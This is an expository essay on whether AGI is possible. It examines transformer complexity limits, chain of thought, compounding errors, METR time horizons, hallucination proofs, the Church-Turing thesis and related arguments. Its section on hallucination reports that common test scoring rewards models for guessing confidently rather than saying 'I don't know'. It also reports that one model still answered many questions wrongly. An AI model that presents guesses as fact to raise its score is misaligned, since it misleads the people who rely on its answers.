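TC<sup>0</sup> includes multiplying long numbers and sorting long lists, but probably not tracking a ball under shuffled cups. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and the task is to find where the ball ends up after *n* instructions such as "swap cups 2 and 5". Following the ball one swap at a time takes *n* steps. It is faster to work in parallel, combining the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, the next two into another and so on, and then combining the results in pairs. A thousand swaps take ten rounds this way, and a million take twenty. But the number of rounds still grows with *n*, and most complexity theorists believe that no TC<sup>0</sup> circuit can avoid this growth.

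Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has proved that TC<sup>0</sup> leaves out any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their result concerns exact answers on long enough inputs. Combining a million swaps in pairs takes only twenty rounds, so a network with dozens of layers may be deep enough for any list of swaps that fits into its input.

### Writing down intermediate steps

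The problem becomes easy if the model can take notes, writing down where the ball is after each swap. Each note depends only on the previous note and the next swap, so the model can write it in a single pass. Researchers call these notes a chain of thought, and most current language models use them.

Merrill and Sabharwal said in 2022 that their proof does not cover a transformer that reads its own earlier output. They analysed that case in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) and found that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many intermediate steps it is allowed to write.

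| Steps allowed for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Any finite-state problem, such as the five cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state problem is one that a device can solve by reading the input once while remembering only which of a fixed number of states it is in. For the cups, the states are the five places the ball can be.

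The proof shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, which moves a head along a tape to read and write symbols. Each token the transformer generates records one step of the machine. The transformer can't store the tape, so it must infer from these records which symbol is under the head. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's summary, the transformer adds up the head's movements to get its current position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that step. A computation of *t* steps on a Turing machine therefore takes the transformer about *t* tokens.

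More steps continue to add power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, write CoT(*r*(*n*)) for the class of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with about *r*(*n*) steps. They prove that for any *ε* > 0 and any reasonable *r*(*n*) ≥ *n*,

CoT(*r*(*n*)) ⊊ CoT(*r*(*n*)<sup>1+*ε*</sup>),

which means that the second class contains everything in the first and something more. For example, some problem is solvable with about *n*<sup>2.01</sup> steps but not with about *n*<sup>2</sup>. A limit that someone proves for one number of steps may therefore disappear with a slightly larger number. Words are not the only way to add steps either. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that send their vectors through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text.

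These results are about what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal also use an idealised form of attention, and they warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. So the 2023 paper shows that the 2022 theorem can't be used to argue that language models are unable to solve some problems in P, but it doesn't show that they can solve all of them.

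### External memory and tools

According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps. But a real model can read only a limited input, a few hundred thousand tokens in their example, so it eventually runs out of room for its notes. If the system has external memory, where it can save notes to files and load them again, only the available storage limits how much it can remember. The computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model with such a memory can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

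Ordinary computers have the same division of labour. A processor chip on its own has a fixed number of possible states, so it can't check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match. This limit doesn't apply to the whole computer, which also has memory.

A model with a tool for running code doesn't have to follow a million swaps itself, because it can write a few lines of code to track them. The model still has to recognise that the problem calls for a program and write the right one, and no theorem about TC<sup>0</sup> establishes how well it can do that.

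An AI system with enough steps, memory and tools has only the limits that computers in general have. For instance, no program can solve the halting problem, and probably none can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. As far as anyone knows, people can't do these things either, so these limits don't separate machines from people.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. They called this the parallelism tradeoff and presented it as speculation. The tradeoff still applies with chain of thought. The model can do what the theorem ruled out for a single pass, but this takes more time because it has to write its notes one after another.

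### Errors that accumulate

Long chains of steps raise a different worry, which is that a mistake anywhere could spoil the result. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this an argument against language models in talks he gave in 2023. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability *e*, that errors are independent of one another, and that nothing later can repair them. The probability that all *n* steps are correct is then

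*P* = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *e* is 0.01, *P* is 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000.

The mathematics is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing can repair an error. If the system finds and repairs a proportion *c* of its errors, the effective error rate falls to *e*(1 − *c*). With *e* still at 0.01, the chance of completing 1,000 steps changes with *c* as follows.

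| Errors caught and repaired | Chance that 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |

Catching 99% of errors is realistic for some kinds of work and not for others. A programmer's tests can show within seconds that a change broke something, but a bad decision about which product to build may look fine for a year. A system also fails to correct its errors if it has the same blind spot when checking its work as when doing it.

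The argument also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose a model misinterprets one task in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other ninety-nine. Its error rate per step is still 1%, yet it completes 99% of tasks, however long they are.

LeCun applied the formula to language models because they produce text one token at a time and each token depends on the earlier ones. People also speak one word at a time, but they can correct a bad word in the next sentence. The formula fits a process that can't look back at its earlier output better than it fits a model that can read its own notes.

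Even if the argument worked, it would not apply to all machines. LeCun still holds that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French outlet Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). But he considers human-level machines possible and works on other designs, which learn to predict what happens in the world rather than the next token. It is therefore a mistake to cite him as someone who thinks AGI is impossible, because his claim is about one architecture.

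### The Illusion of Thinking

Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) as evidence that machines can't cope with unfamiliar inputs. In that paper, researchers at Apple tested how language models handle long chains of steps, using four puzzles whose size they could adjust: moving disks between pegs, swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and getting a group across a river in a small boat. They compared standard models with "thinking" versions, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

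On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the thinking models and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the thinking models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The thinking models could solve larger puzzles before this happened, but the Apple researchers concluded that they eventually met the same fundamental limitations.

Size matters so much in the disk puzzle, known as the Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, or 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. Seven disks take 127 moves, ten take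 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgements credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, makes two main objections. One is that the models had to print every move, so the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. The other is that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs of travellers can't all get across under the rules in a boat for three, but the scoring counted this as a failure by the model. The reply concludes that the tests didn't distinguish "reasoning from typing".

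The objection about unsolvable puzzles is right, and those results are worthless. The objection about output limits is right for the largest towers but does not explain the whole collapse. At about ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution takes roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that the Apple researchers allowed, yet the models already failed nearly every time at that size.

A sudden collapse is not by itself evidence that the models can't reason. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so with a constant error rate per move, adding a disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. A graph of success rate against number of disks would show a sudden drop, even though the model is equally accurate on every move.

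The river puzzle doesn't fit this explanation. In the Apple experiments, a model could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, yet go wrong after about four moves in a river puzzle that takes only eleven. The reply makes the related point that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. One plausible reason for the difference is that solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common in training data and solutions to large river puzzles are not, which would support the worry that these models relied on familiar patterns.

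The paper remains evidence that the language models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures when they had to work without tools. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere if they had to write down a thousand moves. A program of a few lines can list the moves for *n* disks, so a system that can run code needs only to write that program. The experiment's results therefore don't carry over to deployed systems that have tools.

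### How long a task AI systems can complete

The research organisation METR measures how AI systems do on longer and more varied tasks, mostly in software. It times skilled people on each task, tests AI systems on the same tasks, and estimates each system's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for its model Claude Opus 4.6.

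If *e* were fixed for language models, as a simple reading of LeCun's argument suggests, time horizons would not grow like this. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that agents might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, a horizon of 3.5 minutes implies an 18% chance of failure per minute, and one of 12 hours implies about 0.1%. Better training and better error correction could both have contributed to this fall in the failure rate.

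But completing half of all tasks is not enough for most jobs. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>, where *h* is the 50% time horizon. A system with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take people just under four hours, but 99% only of tasks that take about ten minutes.

Measured reliability can be worse than this. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, were a 50% success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of only 27 minutes. If its failure rate were constant throughout a task, the model would have failed about 6% of half-hour tasks rather than 20%. A likely explanation is that some short tasks contain a step that the model can't do at all. If so, some failures aren't rare slips, and repeating the attempt won't always help.

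This is the best evidence in METR's data for the worry about reliability. A company can use a system that fails one task in five if someone checks the results, but it can't let such a system run its payroll unsupervised. An AGI would have to be more reliable than that on a broad range of tasks, and at least as reliable as the people whose work it matches.

METR's numbers are also uncertain, especially the largest. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over twenty. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. Its figure for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, is only "at least 16 hours". METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. The measurements therefore can't show that systems will soon do month-long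 projects unaided, and they don't show a fixed task length beyond which language models must fail.

### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that language models can never stop hallucinating. One might conclude from this that they can never be reliable enough for AGI.

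Xu and colleagues define a world by a function *f* that gives the one correct answer to each question. A model trains on examples of questions with their answers, with no limit on their number. It hallucinates with respect to *f* if, however long it has trained, its answer to some question *s* differs from *f*(*s*).

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. With three models and three questions, it works like this.

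| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer *f* | no | no | yes |

To construct *f*, one goes down the diagonal and reverses each answer. Model A is then wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, with each stage of a model's training as a separate row. Xu and colleagues also give a version in which every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

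Xu and colleagues prove that a single function *f* defeats every model that runs in polynomial time, which includes every current language model. So their proof contains no quantifier shift at this point. For the class of all computable models, they prove only that each model has some *f* on which it fails.

They argue that real models must hallucinate too, because the formal world is part of the real world. This doesn't follow. *f* is "correct" only because the proof defines it that way, and it is defined using the models' answers, not facts such as the capital of France or the side effects of a drug. The proof shows that no model can learn every computable function, but not that a model must make mistakes about the questions people ask. The Ingenia Theorem has much the same gap in its step from an arbitrary distribution to human behaviour.

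The argument would also apply to people. One could write down a person's answers to any list of yes-or-no questions and define *f* as the opposite answers. Every answer the person gave would then be wrong according to *f*, but we would learn nothing from this about how well informed they are.

Even errors on infinitely many questions may not matter in practice. A model that answered every question of up to a billion words correctly and every longer one wrongly would make infinitely many errors, but nobody would ever see them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the diagonal argument but argues that enough good training data can make hallucinations as rare as one likes.

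Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about *f* from outside its training examples, for instance from a database, although they consider it an open question how well this works at scale. Adding a fixed program to the model is not enough, because the combination is still a computable function, and one could construct a new *f* that the combination gets wrong. But a system that can look up the right answer no longer has to infer it from examples. Xu and colleagues still conclude that nobody should let language models make safety-critical decisions without external aids such as human control, which is sensible advice about trained models on their own.

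In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) treats the inside of a language model as an auction in which components with partial knowledge compete to influence the answer. Ideally, each component's input would accurately reflect its knowledge, the answer would be no more confident than the components' knowledge justifies, every relevant component would contribute, and the answer would be the best their knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that these four properties can't all hold when the components compete over a fact they have in common.

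For example, a model may know that two countries were negotiating over trade but not how the talks ended. It could invent a treaty, which would be untruthful, or say it knows nothing, which would ignore what it does know. It could also report the talks and admit that it doesn't know the outcome. That answer may disappoint the user, but a person with the same knowledge couldn't give a better one, and most people would call it correct.

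Karpowicz's title suggests a much broader result than his theorems establish. He says they are not "a proof that every model or every query must fail". Without competition or disagreement between components, the conflict can disappear, and his results depend on how one accounts for each component's contribution. He also defines hallucination as excess confidence. By his definition, a model that assigns 95% confidence to an answer when its components justify only 80% is hallucinating, even if the answer is true.

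### Saying "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is unavoidable for every system. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the stored questions, do well-formed calculations, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would be far from an AGI, but it would never hallucinate.

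Kalai and colleagues do think that errors are inevitable for a base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text but had no further training. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. They prove that the share of such facts that a well-calibrated base model gets wrong is roughly the share that appears only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of questions about birthdays. This holds even if the training data contains no errors.

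Further training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has none. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points if *t* is 0.9, and telling the model about the penalty. Answering then raises its expected score only if it is more than *t* confident. They published a later version of the argument in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

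OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini does slightly better under the usual scoring. But if each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Abstaining cut errors by about two thirds and hardly changed the number of right answers. Still, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so it often answered when it should have abstained.

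Abstention also has a drawback that no method of training can remove. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system can avoid all hallucination by never answering, and that for some problems there is a trade-off between avoiding false answers and answering a wide range of questions. This resembles Panigrahy and Sharan's result that an accurate system must sometimes decline to answer. The trade-off would count against AGI only if people could avoid it. Doctors, for example, face a similar trade-off, because refusing to diagnose uncertain cases would prevent some errors but leave many patients without a diagnosis.

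## Common errors and how to test an impossibility argument

People have concluded that AGI is impossible from six lines of argument, ranging from Searle's Chinese room to the theorems about transformers. In each case, the conclusion follows from what the argument shows only with a further premise.

| Argument | What it shows | What people conclude | Missing premise | What remains without the error |
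|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's Chinese room | At most, that running a program is not enough for understanding | Computers cannot be generally intelligent | Some intellectual task requires the kind of understanding that the man in the room lacks | A dispute about minds, which leaves performance open |
| Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman on living bodies | Probably nobody can list every use of an object in advance | No algorithm can find new uses as people do | A fixed program cannot learn from its surroundings about uses its designers did not foresee | A practical question about how long a robot would have to search |
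| Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem | No consistent formal system with enough arithmetic proves its own Gödel sentence | No machine can match the human mind | A machine's assertions form such a system, and people can know that it is consistent | Gödel's disjunction: either no machine matches the mind, or some problems are absolutely unsolvable |
| Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems | Nobody can now predict a brain in detail, and success in training does not guarantee success in a changed world | No machine will ever be an AGI | General intelligence requires a model that predicts the brain | A warning about reliability |
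| Van Rooij and colleagues on learning | If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no fast method learns from every distribution that a computer can sample quickly | No fast method can learn human behaviour | Human behaviour is one of the hard cases | A reminder that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it |
| Merrill and Sabharwal on transformers | In a single pass, a transformer solves only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> | AI systems can never be generally intelligent | Real systems make only one pass, and no other design does better | A real limit on single passes |

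The usual argument from the Chinese room equivocates on "understand", and Landgrebe and Smith's short argument equivocates on "model". A defender can remove an equivocation by using one meaning throughout, but this usually turns one of the premises into a claim that needs evidence. For example, the argument from the Chinese room becomes valid if "understand" always means "have conscious mental content", but its defender must then show that general intelligence requires conscious mental content.

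Lucas's argument can be stated so that its conclusion follows from its premises, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true, particularly whether people can tell that a complicated system is consistent. Landgrebe and Smith's argument also becomes valid once they add the premise that intelligence requires emulating the brain, and the dispute is then over whether that premise is true.

The Ingenia Theorem and the theorem about TC<sup>0</sup> differ from the previous arguments because critics mostly accept the mathematics. Both theorems establish limits, but on something narrower than machines in general. Extending the Ingenia Theorem would take a new theorem about the distribution of human behaviour, and extending the TC<sup>0</sup> theorem would take one about systems with notes and tools. Merrill and Sabharwal never claimed that their TC<sup>0</sup> result rules out AGI, so the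 error is made by readers who apply it too broadly.

### Competence at every possible problem

Some arguments wrongly define AGI as requiring competence at every possible problem, which people don't have either. An argument circulating online as the "Infinite Choice Barrier" is a clear example.

It starts from a common definition, on which an AGI performs all cognitive tasks at or above human level. Let *X* be a set of problems, *Φ*(*x*) the best possible answer to problem *x*, and *π*(*x*) the answer that a program *π* gives. The claimed theorem is that for every program *π* and every *ε* > 0, some problem *x* in *X* satisfies

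Loss(*π*(*x*), *Φ*(*x*)) ≥ *ε*,

where the loss measures how far the program's answer is from the best one. In words, every program falls short of the best answer somewhere. The argument concludes that AGI is uncomputable.

The definition asked for human level, but the theorem compares the program with perfection. A chess program that beats every living player will still make some moves that are not the best available. To show that a program falls below human level, the argument would need a problem on which

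Loss(*π*(*x*), *Φ*(*x*)) > Loss(*h*(*x*), *Φ*(*x*)),

where *h*(*x*) is a person's answer. Its author grants that people can be wrong about such problems. So a person only has to reach some decision, while a machine has to reach the best one.

The proof also draws the wrong conclusion from Rice's theorem, which, as Brcic and Yampolskiy explain, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to other properties of programs. The theorem implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program's answers are always close to the best. Such a program could still exist. Similarly, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program answers "yes" to every question, but anyone can write a one-line program that always answers "yes".

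A corrected version of the theorem is true for some sets of problems. If *X* contains every question of the form "does this program halt?", every program will get some of them wrong or fail to answer them. But nobody knows of a person who could answer them all either.

Another claim in the argument is that a system with a finite set of symbols can't form a concept outside that set. If so, a machine that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at the idea that time is relative. This is an equivocation on "symbol", because a computer's basic symbols are like letters, and new concepts don't need new letters. Einstein explained relativity in an alphabet that was centuries old. Having a finite set of symbols is therefore no reason to doubt that a machine could have made his discovery, though it is fair to doubt it for other reasons.

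A third part of the argument is that prediction and learning are impossible for quantities with extreme outliers, such as the returns on new businesses, because the average can be infinite. For example, the average is infinite if an outcome exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*, for every *x* of at least 1. But a program can still learn from data that half of the outcomes are below 2 and nine in ten are below 10. An entrepreneur facing the same distribution can't calculate a finite average either.

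After readers objected, the essayist at The Hinternet adopted a definition that avoids most of these problems. It requires only that a system could in principle learn any intellectual task that a human could do. This excludes tasks that no human can do, and the system doesn't need to know how to do the tasks at the start. To count against the possibility of AGI under this definition, the Infinite Choice Barrier would have to present a problem that a person could learn to solve but the system could not.

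The amended definition still leaves "a human" and "in principle" ambiguous. If "a human" means any human at all, the machine has to match the best mathematician and the best translator at once, which no single person does. Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower standard, a well-educated adult. "In principle" sets no time limit, so a machine that needed a million years to learn Karakalpak would qualify. Majumdar's definition avoids this problem by including a budget.

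### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

People who believe AGI is possible make the same kinds of error. Some claim Turing proved that a computer can do whatever a brain does, but in 1936 he and Alonzo Church were studying effective methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a person with pencil and paper who only follows the instructions. Long division is an example. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method.

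The thesis is therefore about what a clerk can calculate by rote. It leaves open whether brains do anything that such a clerk could not. According to The Brains Blog's *The Church-Turing Fallacy*, the philosopher Jack Copeland coined the term "Church-Turing fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from Church and Turing's work that the mind is a computation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers on both sides of the Chinese room dispute have misread the Church–Turing thesis. The Churchlands claimed that Turing's results show a suitable computer can compute any rule-governed function, but those results imply that no Turing machine can compute certain precisely defined functions. One such function has the value 1 for *n* if the *n*th Turing machine halts and 0 if it doesn't. Searle wrote in 1992 that "Church's thesis" trivially implies that a computer could simulate the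 operations of the brain.

Church, Turing and others defined effective methods in very different ways, but their definitions all pick out the same functions. Some writers have made the related error of taking this agreement as evidence that no machine of any kind could compute more. The definitions were all attempts to capture what a person can calculate by rote, so their agreement is evidence only about that.

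A machine that took one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third and so on would complete infinitely many steps within two moments. It could work out whether any given Turing machine halts by running it and seeing whether it stops. The idea contains no contradiction, although nobody knows how to build such a machine. It is an open question whether the laws of physics allow any machine to compute things that a Turing machine cannot.

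In 2006, an encyclopedia of the philosophy of science published a passage under Gualtiero Piccinini's name that contained the Church-Turing fallacy, although he is a critic of it. According to his account in the Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, he had written that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers can perform any computation until they run out of memory, and that if, in addition, mental processes are computations, computers can reproduce them. Someone cut the second "if" and joined the sentences, so the published version inferred from Turing's thesis alone that computers can reproduce mental processes.

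The missing premise may be true, but it needs its own evidence. Piccinini (2007) argues in *Computationalism, The Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that the Church–Turing thesis provides no support for the view that the mind is a computation, though it is relevant to that view.

### From a simulable brain to a machine someone can build

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle that does cover brains. It states that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, since he held that an ordinary one can't perfectly simulate a system whose states vary continuously. The principle is now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, although neither Church nor Turing proposed it. Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument that people base on it:

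1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the operator *U*(*t*) = e<sup>−*iHt*/*ħ*</sup> turns the state of a closed system into its state a time *t* later, where *H* describes the system's energy and *ħ* is a constant of nature.
3. By the principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate these changes.
4. Therefore nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating a brain.

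Landgrebe and Smith first object, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture about physics that nobody has proved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a weaker version is unsettled, namely that an ordinary computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes. Pour-El and Richards showed in 1981 that solutions of the wave equation can start from computable conditions and develop in a way that would violate this weaker version, but nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible.

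Their second objection is that the simulation requires *H* and the brain's initial state, which nobody could measure for so many particles. This refutes anyone who argues that because physics permits simulating a brain, engineers will soon build an AGI that way. But Landgrebe and Smith make the opposite error when they infer that an AGI can never exist from the fact that nobody can obtain the models in practice.

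The principle also doesn't specify how long a simulation would take. Another conjecture, the extended Church-Turing thesis, covers this. In one version, if a device computes something in *T* steps, a Turing machine can do it in *T*<sup>*k*</sup> steps, for some fixed *k*. Even if this is true, a *k* of 3 would turn a million steps into 10<sup>18</sup>, which would take about 32 years at a billion steps a second.

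The third objection is that an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict its open surroundings. This objection is weaker, because a living engineer also follows only one path and doesn't predict everything around her. A simulated engineer would not need to exceed those limits to design bridges as well as she does.

If the principle is true, the argument shows that no law of physics prevents a computer from simulating a brain, which counts against a claim that AGI is physically impossible. It does not show how to build AGI.

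### From a function a network can represent to one it can learn

Another popular argument for AGI relies on the universal approximation theorems, which Landgrebe and Smith credit to Cybenko and to Hornik, Stinchcombe and White. The theorems concern simple neural networks of the form

*g*(*x*) = *C* *σ*(*Ax* + *b*),

where *σ* is a fixed curve applied to each unit of the network, and training adjusts the numbers in *A*, *b* and *C*. Let *f* be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs *K*. For every *ε* > 0, there is a network *g* with

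|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < *ε* for every *x* in *K*,

provided that *σ* is not a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, then some network comes as close to it as one likes. Enthusiasts infer that training a large enough network will produce intelligence.

The most important of Landgrebe and Smith's three objections is that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. Inferring the second claim from the first is a scope shift. For example, some network matches a secure cipher on all messages up to a given length, but nobody can learn that network from examples.

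The network may also be too large to build. A network with 300 on-off switches as input can store an arbitrary function by using one unit for each combination of switch settings. That takes 2<sup>300</sup> units, far more than anyone could build. Functions with more structure need far fewer, but the theorem does not show that intelligence is one of them.

Their second objection is that the theorem covers only a bounded set of inputs. A network that closely matches *x*<sup>2</sup> for inputs between 0 and 10 may be very wrong at 1,000. This is a fair warning about unfamiliar cases, but a person's eyes and ears also have a bounded range, and lives are finite, so a bounded set could hold every input a person will ever receive.

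The third objection is that the theorem assumes a fixed function, while people respond differently to the same question on different days. Counting a person's whole history as part of the input answers this objection, but makes the function much harder to learn. Landgrebe and Smith accept that what a network can represent is not the bottleneck, so both sides should be arguing about learning.

### From a model of the brain to a computing brain

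Some arguments for AGI begin with the claim that neuroscience has shown the brain to be a computer. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff disputes this claim in *The Idealized Mind* (2025). He accepts that scientists can study the brain with computational models, but denies that their success is evidence that neurons literally compute.

He gives an example in The Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*. One model of a neural system uses the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a formula that can pick out edges in an image. The formula assumes exact derivatives, infinitely precise numbers and a curve that extends to infinity, none of which a nervous system has. It may still describe roughly what neurons do, just as equations describe the weather even though clouds don't solve them.

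The philosopher Corey Maley worries that this reasoning proves too much, because it would imply that nothing physical ever computes. A laptop can't store an infinite curve either. Kirchhoff answers that a computer can approximate the formula to any chosen finite precision, which he thinks is enough to avoid that conclusion. But if approximation is good enough for a laptop, a rougher approximation may be good enough for neurons. Kirchhoff has a better case against inferring from models that brains compute than against the idea that they do, which other evidence might support.

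The possibility of AGI doesn't depend on whether brains compute. A pocket calculator adds either way, and a machine could do other intellectual tasks by methods that brains don't use. The dispute over whether brains compute does weaken the argument that AGI is possible because brains are computers and another computer could do the same things.

Refuting an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. The universal approximation theorems don't show that AGI is possible, but it may be possible anyway. It may also be impossible for a reason that no one arguing against its possibility has found.

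### Seven questions

One can test a new argument by asking the following questions in order.

1. Which capability does the argument claim that machines lack, and how strong is the "cannot"? Proving theorems is a capability that anyone can check, while "real thought" may not be. The "cannot" may be logical, physical, practical or limited to present methods, and each kind needs different support.
2. What does each formal term stand for in the physical machine? Lucas's "theorems of the system", for example, could be descriptions of a computer's steps or statements that the computer asserts.
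3. In what order do the quantifiers stand? Writing out "every" and "some" in both the premises and the conclusion shows whether the order has changed or a particular case has replaced "some". The Ingenia Theorem goes wrong here, when "some distribution" becomes "the distribution of human behaviour".
4. Would the same reasoning rule out brains, or a task that machines already do? If it would, the argument contains an error, even if nobody has located it yet.
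5. Do humans meet the standard? If the standard is never making a mistake, or solving every possible problem, they don't.
6. Does the argument cover all machines or only one design? LeCun's argument about accumulating errors is about language models, and he thinks other designs could reach human level.
7. What observation would count against it? If its defenders would explain away every success, they are arguing about how to use a word.

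The questions about capability, terms and quantifiers come first because careful reading is often enough to answer them. The answers may also show that an argument isn't about AGI. A bad answer to a later question doesn't always refute an argument, since an argument about one design can be sound as long as nobody applies it to other designs. An argument can also have good answers to all seven questions and still be unsound because a premise is false.

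### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They don't claim that AGI is impossible, but people who doubt that language models could become generally intelligent can draw on their argument, so it is a good one to test with the seven questions.

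By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, or what a speaker uses the expression to achieve. The intent of "Open the window!" involves a real window. To understand *e* is to work out *i*. Training data that consists only of form contains the expressions but not the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn from it which intents go with which expressions.

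They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus does well at small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can only send a vague, friendly reply that B used to give to similar-sounding messages. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is and has no useful advice.

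#### What the octopus lacks

Bender and Koller claim that the octopus can't connect words with things outside language. They hold that such a connection is impossible a priori, which is close to true by definition given what they mean by "meaning". They also claim that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Only the second claim matters for AGI, because it is about performance. It also separates them from Searle, who supposed that the answers from his room were perfect.

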